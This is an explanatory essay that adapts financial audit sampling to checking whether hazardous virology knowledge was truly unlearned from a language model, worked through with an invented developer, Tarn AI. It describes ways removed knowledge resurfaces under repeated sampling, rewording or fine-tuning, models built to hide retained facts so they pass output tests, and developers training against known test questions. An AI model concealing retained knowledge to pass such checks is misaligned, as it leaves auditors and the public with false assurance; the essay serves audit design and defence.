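The independent evaluation is usually the last chance to catch a failed removal. It can go wrong if the evaluators use questions the removal team trained against, if they report to the manager whose launch depends on a pass, or if an executive can ignore the result. To test the design, the auditor finds out who writes the questions, whether the passing score was set before anyone saw the results, and who can overrule a failing result.

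To test whether the controls work in practice, the auditor reads past evaluations and checks what happened to each release that failed. A blocked release is good evidence that the control worked, like an invoice that the clerk sent back to a supplier. If every model has passed, the removals may all have worked, or the evaluators may be unable to recognise a failure.

The auditor can test the evaluators by giving them models with known flaws. To make one, the auditor trains a copy of the model on hazardous text until some of the removed knowledge returns. The evaluators receive several such copies mixed with sound ones, without being told which are which. The sound copies expose evaluators who fail every model.

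This test comes close to measuring control risk directly, because it measures how often the evaluation misses a material failure. If the evaluators catch five out of five flawed models, their miss rate is below about 45% at 95% confidence, and if they catch nine out of nine, it is below about 28%. The models should be flawed in different ways. One might contain a single complete procedure, while another might refuse direct questions but answer reworded ones. Because these copies are dangerous, they should stay on the developer's secure computers until the auditor has seen them deleted.

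### From the tested model to the released one

A good evaluation is of little use if the developer releases a different model from the one tested. Staff may upload an earlier checkpoint by mistake, or release a compressed copy that nobody tested. The developer can detect this with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file. In practice, any change to the file changes the hash. The control is well designed if the developer computes the hash when the evaluation begins and compares it with the hash of the released file. The evidence is strongest when the auditor computes both hashes.

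This is easy for open weights, since anyone can download the file. For a model kept on the developer's servers, the auditor needs access to those servers or a trustworthy report of what they are running. Xue and colleagues describe proposals to support unlearning proofs with trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a processor. The same hardware might be able to report the hash of the model in use.

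Later changes can also undo a removal, such as when the developer trains the model further, connects it to a search tool or starts offering a fine-tuning service. It is better for the auditor to start with the servers' log of the versions they ran and trace each version back to an approval and a new evaluation, because the approval forms show only the changes that somebody submitted. If there are hundreds of changes a year, the auditor can use attribute sampling.

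If a model's weights are open, the auditor should give the developer no credit for controlling changes that users make after downloading the model. The claim's limit on an attacker's effort has to cover those changes.

### A scale for control risk

The scale below is illustrative. No audit standard sets these levels for unlearning.

| Control risk | Evidence the auditor needs |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | None. This is also the rating if a control has failed and no later control would catch the result |
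| 0.5 | The relevant controls are well designed. The auditor has reconciled the data counts, compared the settings with the validated ones, matched the hashes and traced later changes. The evaluators caught at least five flawed models and missed none |
| 0.3 | All of the above. The auditor has also re-performed the removal or randomly chosen segments of it, and the developer's check on its filter found the planted documents of every important kind. The evaluators caught at least nine flawed models, missed none, and do not report to the managers responsible for the launch |

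The two lower figures are the evaluators' 45% and 28% bounds, rounded up. The other requirements exist because a failure elsewhere could make those bounds irrelevant. The scale stops at 0.3 because a rating of 0.1 would require 29 flawed models, and the auditor would have to be very sure that those models resembled real failures.

A good evaluation can make up for a filter that misses some material, because the evaluators test the model after filtering. It cannot make up for an item missing from the list if the evaluators take their questions from that list, and it cannot detect later changes. The auditor should not multiply the separate miss rates for the filter check and the evaluation, because both may overlook the same obscure material.

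Consider an invented developer, Tarn AI, that filters virology from its training data and plans to release the weights. The auditor finds the following:

| Control | Finding |
|---|---|
| List | It contains 49 of the specialist's 50 items, and Tarn adds the other before training |
| Filtering | The counts agree. Tarn's check finds all 60 planted papers but only 41 of 60 planted forum posts |
| Training run | The auditor re-runs 59 randomly chosen segments, and all match within the noise |
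| Evaluation | The team reports to the board. It catches nine flawed models out of nine and passes all three sound ones |
| Released weights | The hash does not match that of the tested model |
| Later changes | Tarn trained the model for two more days to make its answers friendlier. A manager approved this as a minor change, and nobody repeated the evaluation |

Most of this is impressive, but the auditor sets control risk at 1.0 because the two extra days of training came after the evaluation, and none of the remaining controls would show whether that training brought hazardous knowledge back. The auditor gives no credit for the nine flawed models because the evaluators never saw the model that Tarn plans to release.

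Tarn can fix this by having the same team evaluate the final version with the same procedure, and by changing its rules so that any further training requires a new evaluation. If the model passes and the hashes match, the auditor can lower control risk to 0.5 and make somewhat fewer probes of the released model. The auditor still can't lower it to 0.3, because Tarn's check missed 19 forum posts. The rating doesn't have to return to 1.0, though, because the evaluators should notice if the model learned anything important from such posts, provided they ask about it.

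### Access, independence and the law

An outsider who can only send questions to a model cannot perform most of these tests. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels that describe how much confidence an audit provides. AAL-1 is the best current practice. At AAL-2, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, auditors see more non-public information and rely less on the company's statements. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out material deception, but the researchers do not consider AAL-3 or AAL-4 feasible yet.

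*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) notes that AAL-2 calls for engagements lasting months or longer and gives auditors the authority to interview staff. An auditor would probably need this kind of access to give a rating of 0.5 on the scale above, and could hardly justify 0.3 without being present before training began. Even then, the rating would assume that Tarn had not hidden a second training run or a private copy of the data, a possibility that nobody can rule out below AAL-4.

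Neither ISO/IEC 42001 nor AEF-1 would be enough on its own to lower control risk for an unlearning claim. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI, and Anthropic and OpenAI both hold certificates under it. According to Bodkin and colleagues, auditors applying it check whether management processes exist. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for outside evaluators, sets conditions for access to systems, data and documents, but does not require access to the development process, the code or the staff.

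Interviews may become more important as AI systems write more of the software. Bodkin and colleagues cite reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. They propose that auditors ask the responsible staff to explain a piece of work without help from AI, and that the work stop if the staff cannot explain it. Adding this to the walkthrough in an unlearning audit would be useful, since an engineer may have approved an AI-written filter without understanding it.

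A developer's internal auditors could do some of the testing. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, describe a team that reports directly to the board and examines the models, the systems around them, and decisions such as who may override a release gate. They expect findings about models to go out of date fastest and findings about governance slowest. In-house auditors can see sensitive material with less risk of a leak, which would help with planted documents and flawed models, but their independence is more open to doubt than an outside firm's.

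Outside auditors also have a conflict of interest if the developer chooses and pays them. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose financial ties, that people wait before moving between audit and industry jobs, and that researchers look for other ways to pay for audits. They also want findings to lapse automatically when an important assumption stops being true. Tarn's 0.5 rating would lapse with the next round of training.

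The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which many leading developers have signed, requires some of this. Gomez and colleagues explain that signatories must assign responsibility for assessing whether they manage systemic risks adequately, and must report the results to the board or an equivalent body. The code lets them choose who does the assessment and how, so a developer could comply by using an internal team instead of an outside auditor.

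## Setting the size of outcome tests on a released model

Tarn AI, the hypothetical developer that filters virology from its training data, has a control risk of 0.5 once its evaluators have passed the final version of its model. A developer with a better check on its filter could be rated 0.3, and one with an uncorrected control failure would stay at 1.0. The auditor must now use the rating to decide how many probes to run on the released model. No audit standard gives numbers for this, so the plan below, like the ratings, is a proposal.

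### From a control rating to a number of probes

Suppose the auditor wants an audit risk of 5%. Inherent risk is 1 because Tarn will release the weights, and analytical procedures risk is 1 because the auditor has no other direct evidence about the model yet. The audit risk equation then gives a maximum risk of incorrect acceptance (TD) of 5% if control risk is 1.0, 10% if it is 0.5 and 16.7% if it is 0.3.

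The auditor also needs a tolerable rate. If the rate is 1%, Tarn's claim is false if a user with the stated access and effort could recover more than 1% of the items on the agreed list. The auditor picks items at random from this list of several thousand and probes each selected item once. A probe that draws out the knowledge is a hit, and the model fails if there is a single hit.

Let $t$ be the tolerable rate. The formula for a clean test of controls then gives the number of independent probes:

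$$n = \frac{\ln(TD)}{\ln(1-t)}.$$

At a control risk of 0.5, the auditor needs 230 probes, because $\ln(0.10)/\ln(0.99) = -2.303/-0.01005 \approx 229.1$, which rounds up to 230. A control risk of 1.0 requires 299 probes, and a control risk of 0.3 requires 179.

The tolerable rate affects the sample size more than the control rating does. At 5%, a common choice for tests of controls, the three samples would be 59, 45 and 35. At 0.1%, with control risk at the maximum, the auditor would need 2,995 probes.

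Failing a model on one hit makes sense only if a model without the knowledge almost never produces one. That rules out multiple-choice questions, because a model can guess the answers. Lucky answers to open questions are also possible. If they occur once in 1,000 probes, a sample of 299 has a 26% chance of containing at least one. The auditor should therefore ask the comparison model, which never trained on the subject, each question that produced a hit, and disregard the hit if that model also answers correctly.

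A model that retains a tolerable 0.1% of the items also has a 26% chance of failing. The auditor can reduce this to 8% by making 473 probes and allowing one hit, with the same 5% risk of accepting a model that retains 1%. The calculations below use the simpler rule of allowing no hits.

### When a probe misses what the model knows

So far, every probe of a retained item succeeds. In practice, a question may fail to draw out an answer that another question would have found. Let $s$ be a probe's sensitivity, the chance that it succeeds when the model has retained the item. A random probe then produces a hit with probability $st$, and

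$$n = \frac{\ln(TD)}{\ln(1-st)}.$$

If probes work half the time, the samples double to 598, 460 and 358.

Sensitivity is low if the auditor takes only one answer to each question. Many unlearning tests use greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs the most probable next token. Chat services usually pick tokens at random according to the probabilities the model gives them, so users may see answers that never appear in a greedy test.

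*Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) measured how often at least one of $k$ sampled answers revealed removed information. On three benchmarks, this rate rose sharply with $k$ for almost every unlearning method tested. In one example, the researchers asked three unlearned models for the new number of bus route 666 to Hel, in Poland. Under greedy decoding, all three gave irrelevant text. When the researchers drew 64 answers from each model, all three produced the right number, 669.

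A model retrained without the news article did the same. Drawing more answers produces more lucky hits as well as more real ones, so the comparison model must get the same number of attempts.

Repeated sampling is an easy way to raise sensitivity. If each answer has a 5% chance of revealing an item, one attempt will usually miss it, but 64 independent attempts will find it 96% of the time. The extra answers take computer time, whereas an expert has to write each new item.

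Sampling can also bound the chance that an answer to a particular question will leak. Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, draw $n$ answers to one question and calculate an upper confidence limit on the leak probability. If none leaks, the limit follows the same formula as for a record of clean removals. For example, 299 clean answers put the leak probability below 1% at 95% confidence.

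When the method was applied to a model that had supposedly unlearned the Harry Potter books, greedy decoding suggested that nothing remained, but sampling produced correct answers. For 38% of the questions, the upper limit on the leak rate was above 10%. Those questions did not necessarily leak 10% of the time, because a small sample can also make the upper limit high. Each limit applies only to the exact wording of the question.

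### Measuring sensitivity on a model that has the knowledge

The auditor cannot work out a probe's sensitivity from the released model alone. If the probe finds nothing, the knowledge may be gone or the probe may be too weak. To tell which, the auditor needs a model that is known to have the knowledge. Tarn could train a copy on the listed material and provide it to the auditor, much like the flawed models used to test its evaluators.

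The auditor runs the probes on this copy and counts how many succeed. If 60 of 120 do, the estimated sensitivity is 50%, but at 95% confidence it could be as low as 42%. A cautious auditor would use the lower figure, which raises the largest sample from 598 to 712.

Yang and Yeung (2026) checked their test this way in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*. In 45 experiments, they taught invented facts to small language models from five families. Their test compares how well a model predicts the removed facts, in wordings it has not seen, with how well it predicts other invented facts it never learned. In all 45 experiments it rejected the model that still had the facts, and in 44 it accepted a model retrained without them. An auditor needs both results because a test that rejected every model would also have perfect sensitivity.

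However, the result depends on how the model hides its knowledge. Yang and Yeung also made models that kept all the facts but had a fixed penalty on the words of the correct answers. In 12 of the 45 experiments, such a model passed all their output-based tests. An auditor who had calibrated those tests only on models that answered freely would have thought the tests almost perfect. Tarn's auditor should therefore also calibrate on copies that have the knowledge but have learned to refuse questions about it, and on copies put through a weak unlearning method.

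*Forget the Data, Keep the Capability* (2026) describes a similar check on an image retrieval system. To make the system leak, the researchers added a component trained on the forgotten images. Their test score moved by 0.40, more than twice the 0.17 they considered detectable.

### Ten wordings of the same question

Auditors have good reason to vary the wording, because tiny changes to an input can bring back something a model seemed to have forgotten. In *The Unseen Threat* (2026), image classifiers recognised about 11% of the forgotten pictures in one dataset, and more than 8% in another, after researchers added noise too faint for people to see.

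Ten wordings of one question give less evidence than ten questions on different topics, because all ten wordings will fail if the model has lost the topic, and several will probably succeed if it has retained it. *Forget the Data, Keep the Capability* likewise warns that results for pictures of the same person are correlated.

Survey statisticians correct for this by multiplying the sample by

$$1 + (k-1)\rho,$$

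where $k$ is the number of probes per topic and $\rho$ is the correlation between their results. With ten wordings and a correlation of 0.5, the multiplier is 5.5. The 598 probes become about 3,290, or 329 topics with ten wordings each. For control risks of 0.5 and 0.3, the auditor needs 253 and 197 topics.

The multiplier slightly overstates the sample needed. Suppose the model either retains a topic or doesn't, and each wording has an independent 50% chance of revealing a retained topic. The results within a topic then have a correlation of about 0.5. Ten wordings would reveal a retained topic 99.9% of the time, so 299 topics would be enough, instead of the 329 that the multiplier gives.

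Under the same assumptions, the auditor would need 598 topics and 598 probes with one wording per topic, or 341 topics and 1,023 probes with three. Most of the saving in topics therefore comes from the first few wordings, and the auditor should use ten only if extra probes cost almost nothing.

Clustering also affects calibration. For another result, with no failures in 45 experiments, Yang and Yeung give an upper limit of 6.4% on the failure rate, assuming the experiments are independent. But the experiments used only nine model architectures, and counting each architecture once raises the limit to 28.3%.

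### Failures that no probe can reveal

A larger sample makes up for weak probes as long as each has some chance of success. It cannot help with a failed removal that none of the auditor's methods can detect. Let $m$ be the chance that a failure which got past the controls is of this kind. For otherwise perfect, independent probes,

$$TD = m + (1-m)(1-t)^n.$$

More probes reduce the second term but leave $m$ unchanged. Suppose $m$ is 10%. A control risk of 1.0 requires a TD of 5%, which no sample can achieve. A control risk of 0.5 allows exactly 10%, which would take an infinite sample. At a control risk of 0.3, the auditor can solve for the second term:

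$$(0.99)^n = \frac{0.1667 - 0.10}{0.90} = 0.074.$$

This gives 259 probes instead of 179.

Financial auditors would call this blind spot nonsampling risk, which the PCAOB expects proper planning and supervision to make negligible. Auditors of unlearning have much less reason to assume it is negligible. Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026) found in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* that image classifiers whose internal representations had not changed usually passed checks based only on their outputs.

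In *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning*, Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026) found that an evaluator missed many known deletions at the false-alarm rate they allowed. They used 502 retrained models, so they knew which training examples each one lacked. For 7.8% of the examples in one test, the evaluator recognised the deletion only when it could use more of the model's internal signals, and it missed other deletions however many signals it used. The experiments show that a test can work well on average and still be useless for particular items, but they concern the influence of individual records, so they do not give a value of $m$ for virology.

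They also show how partial deletion can look complete. Suppose a developer must delete two records, but the evaluator's score depends only on the first. The score will separate models that lack both records from models that have both, but a model that still has the second record will also pass. To find this fault, the auditor needs to calibrate the test with some models that have only one of the two records deleted.

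In Yang and Yeung's experiments, the models with penalised answers passed all the output tests 27% of the time. If a fifth of failed removals took that form, this cause alone would make $m$ about 5%, which is enough to rule out a clean result at the maximum control risk. But these models were deliberately built to defeat the test, and Yang and Yeung recommend it only for methods not designed to do so. An auditor with good evidence of the developer's honesty could use a lower figure.

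A blind spot is easy to confuse with low sensitivity. If half of all probes succeed across a set of flawed models, the probes may succeed half the time on every model, or every time on half of the models and never on the rest. More probes will help only in the first case. To tell the two apart, the auditor has to look at each model separately and count how many the whole set of tests detects.

If the tests catch 29 flawed models out of 29, the auditor can be 95% confident that $m$ is below 10%. To be equally confident that $m$ is below 5%, the auditor needs the tests to catch 59 out of 59, and the models must again be flawed in different ways. Assuming that $m$ is zero would be very hard to defend.

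### Adding tests that work differently

The auditor can reduce the blind spot by adding methods that do not depend on the model's answers, such as measuring how much information about the removed material remains in its internal signals. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) did this for language models of up to 7 billion parameters and found that models with more residual knowledge by this measure were also more vulnerable to attacks that recover it. The measure could detect a model that has only learned to give different answers, but a correlation across models does not show how many failures the measure would miss.

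The auditor can also train the released model a little further and probe it again. Yang and Yeung expect this to catch the models with penalised answers, which would relearn the facts at once. For Tarn, the auditor must do this anyway, because the claim covers users who fine-tune the weights.

All probes of one fine-tuned copy depend on the same training run. If the auditor chose a poor learning rate, hundreds of probes could fail together for a reason unrelated to Tarn's filter. It is better to prepare several copies with different training texts and settings, up to the effort stated in the claim, and count an item as recovered if any copy reveals it. The auditor should leave the sampled items out of the training texts, so that recovering an item is evidence that the model knew it before fine-tuning.

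If the added methods miss 30% of the failures that the original probes could not reveal, the blind spot falls from 10% to 3%. The table shows how the corrections change the sample.

| Assumptions | CR 1.0 | CR 0.5 | CR 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect, independent probes | 299 | 230 | 179 |
| Probes work half the time | 598 | 460 | 358 |
| The same, with ten correlated wordings per topic | 3,290 (329 topics) | 2,530 (253 topics) | 1,970 (197 topics) |
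| All of the above and a 10% blind spot | No sample is enough | No sample is enough | 2,860 (286 topics) |
| All of the above, but a 3% blind spot | 4,270 (427 topics) | 2,890 (289 topics) | 2,160 (216 topics) |

Relying on the controls saves less than it would seem from these numbers, because the auditor can automate most of the probing. The main expense is writing the questions. The WMDP benchmark cost at least $55 a question. At that price, the 132 topics saved in the third row by lowering control risk from 1.0 to 0.3 would cost about $7,000, and testing the controls would probably cost more than that. A good control rating matters more because it allows the auditor to tolerate a blind spot in the outcome tests, but only if the controls cover what those tests miss.

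### When the developer's evaluators have the same blind spot

The calculation for a control risk of 0.3 assumes that only the auditor's tests have the 10% blind spot. If the developer's evaluators use similar questions, they will miss the same failures, just as the clerk and the auditor both trusted the same forged delivery record.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 failed removals, 100 are invisible to both teams. The evaluators earned their rating by catching nine deliberately flawed models, but all nine had faults that the evaluators' questions could reveal. The 30% miss rate therefore applies only to the 900 visible failures. The evaluators miss 270 of those and all 100 invisible ones, so control risk is 37% rather than 30%.

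The auditor then runs the 259 probes that the formula required. These miss about 20 of the 270 visible failures and all 100 invisible ones. Audit risk is therefore 120 in 1,000, or 12%, which is more than twice the target. More probes could catch only those 20 visible failures. With a shared blind spot, audit risk can never fall below the proportion of failures that neither team can see, however good the controls are at catching the rest.

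The auditor could help reveal the problem by designing flawed models, including some with penalised answers, and giving them to the evaluators. If the evaluators pass those models, the auditor should withdraw the 0.3 rating rather than just enlarge the sample. The auditor's own tests should also use questions and methods that the evaluators did not.

### The plan for Tarn

Tarn's control risk is 0.5, so with a 3% blind spot the auditor needs 289 random topics with ten wordings each. This sample covers the ordinary items. The most serious items have a limit of zero, so the auditor tests all of them separately.

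Suppose specialists mark 40 steps as grave. For each step, the auditor tries every elicitation method and draws at least 299 answers to the step's main question, for a total of at least 11,960 answers. If none of the 299 answers to a question leaks, the auditor can be 95% confident that the chance of a leak in the next answer is below 1%. The claim fails if a leak is confirmed for any of the 40 steps, even if the random sample is clean.

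Tarn's check on its filter missed 19 of 60 planted forum posts, so the auditor should do more testing on topics that appear mainly in such posts. Suppose these topics make up a tenth of the list. If all the surviving knowledge is in this group, a 1% rate across the list is a 10% rate within the group. Twenty-two perfect probes within the group are then as likely to find it as 230 spread across the list. The auditor should add these probes to the random sample rather than replace it, since the knowledge may have survived elsewhere.

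Some probes will end in a refusal or gibberish, which doesn't show that the knowledge is gone. The auditor can treat such a probe like a sampled invoice that can't be found. Under the PCAOB's sampling rules, if counting unexamined items as errors would change the conclusion, the auditor has to consider other ways of getting the evidence. If one probe that recovers the knowledge is enough to fail the model, counting even one unanswered probe as an error could change the conclusion. With access to the weights, the auditor can train a copy of the model to stop refusing, or measure the probability the model gives to the correct answer.

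Tarn should not know the questions in advance. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) cites the Volkswagen emissions scandal as an example of a company manipulating a fixed test. A developer could do something similar by training against a published list of questions. Even an honest developer could produce a model that passes only on the wordings used in training. In Yang and Yeung's experiments, methods that trained against particular wordings mostly suppressed only those wordings, and between 77% and 87% of the resulting models failed on new ones.

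The auditor should record the hash of the final model before drawing the topics and writing the questions. Some questions should be in other languages or spread over several messages. The auditor should keep the questions secret and replace them for the next version, because a developer could use the questions the model failed as training data. Reisizadeh and colleagues did this openly to improve unlearning, by adding the most revealing answers to the material the model was meant to forget. On one benchmark, their model then leaked almost nothing in 128 attempts. This is a sensible way to improve a model, but the auditor can no longer use the same questions as an independent test.

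If a hit remains after the comparison with the control model, Tarn fails and the auditor must also reconsider the control rating. Tarn cannot pass by removing only the item the auditor found. After a repair, Tarn needs a new evaluation and the auditor needs a new random sample.

### A minimum for every audit

The equation could shrink the sample much further. Suppose another developer has a control risk of 30% and uses a method with ten clean removals on comparable models, which supports an inherent risk of 26%. TD rises to 64%, and 45 perfect probes would be enough. But this sample would miss a material failure almost two thirds of the time, so it would be unlikely to reveal a mistake in either risk rating.

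A very small test can also be unable to fail any model. Yang and Yeung first compared four removed facts with four that the model had never learned. Eight facts can be divided into two groups of four in 70 ways, so even a perfect separation would occur by chance 1 time in 70. Because they were testing up to 20 candidate models at once, they needed a chance of 1 in 400 or less to fail a model. The test therefore passed all 820 candidates, and would have done so even if they had retained the removed facts. With 16 never-learned facts, the chance of a perfect separation fell to 1 in 4,845, and the test rejected 498 of the same candidates.

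A reasonable minimum is to test every grave item and use the sample size for a control risk of 0.3, which is 179 probes before any corrections. If the ratings are wrong and the removal has failed, a sample of this size has an 83% chance of revealing the failure, assuming perfect probes. Auditors would have to agree on the exact minimum by convention. It should apply even to developers with excellent records, and developers whose controls have failed should get a larger sample.

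### What a pass allows the auditor to state

After a pass, Tarn's auditor could write something like this:

> We tested the model with the recorded hash, both as released and after further training up to the limit in the claim. We probed 289 topics drawn at random from the agreed list and all 40 items marked as grave. We recovered no item that the comparison model could not also supply. If at least 1% of the listed topics had been recoverable, and our methods could reveal this, we would have expected about 93% of such samples to produce at least one hit.

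Including the 3% blind spot, the tests would miss a failed removal about 10% of the time. The report should also give the measured sensitivity, the assumed correlation, and the evidence for the blind spot, so that a reader who disagrees with an assumption can recalculate the result.

The auditor cannot say there is a 93% chance that the knowledge is gone. As with company accounts, that probability also depends on how likely it was, before the tests, that the unlearning had failed.

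The auditor also cannot state that the model is equivalent to one that never learned the material. Of the 322 candidates that passed Yang and Yeung's test, only 28% were statistically equivalent to a model without the facts, even after allowing for differences between repeated retrainings. For the rest, the test had not detected enough knowledge to reject them, which is a much weaker result than equivalence.

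A pass also says little about how many leaks will occur once millions of people use the model. A question with a one in 10,000 chance of leaking will almost certainly survive 299 attempts, but would leak about 100 times in a million. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, offer a way to estimate this risk from a smaller test. They measure each question's probability $p$ of producing the harmful output and convert it to a score,

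$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p).$$

Among the riskiest questions, the logarithm of the share that exceed a given score falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises. Fitting a line to the ten highest scores and extending it gives an estimate of the highest score in a much larger set. In tests that used 900 questions to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the actual value.

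The experiments used requests for instructions for dangerous chemicals and biological agents, but did not involve unlearning. In tests of worst-question risk, the forecasts were too low 34% of the time. The method also assumes that users ask the same kinds of questions as the testers, which a determined attacker would not. Tarn's auditor could add such a forecast for ordinary chat users, with its range of error, but should not use it to extend the audit conclusion to attackers who put in more effort than the claim specifies.
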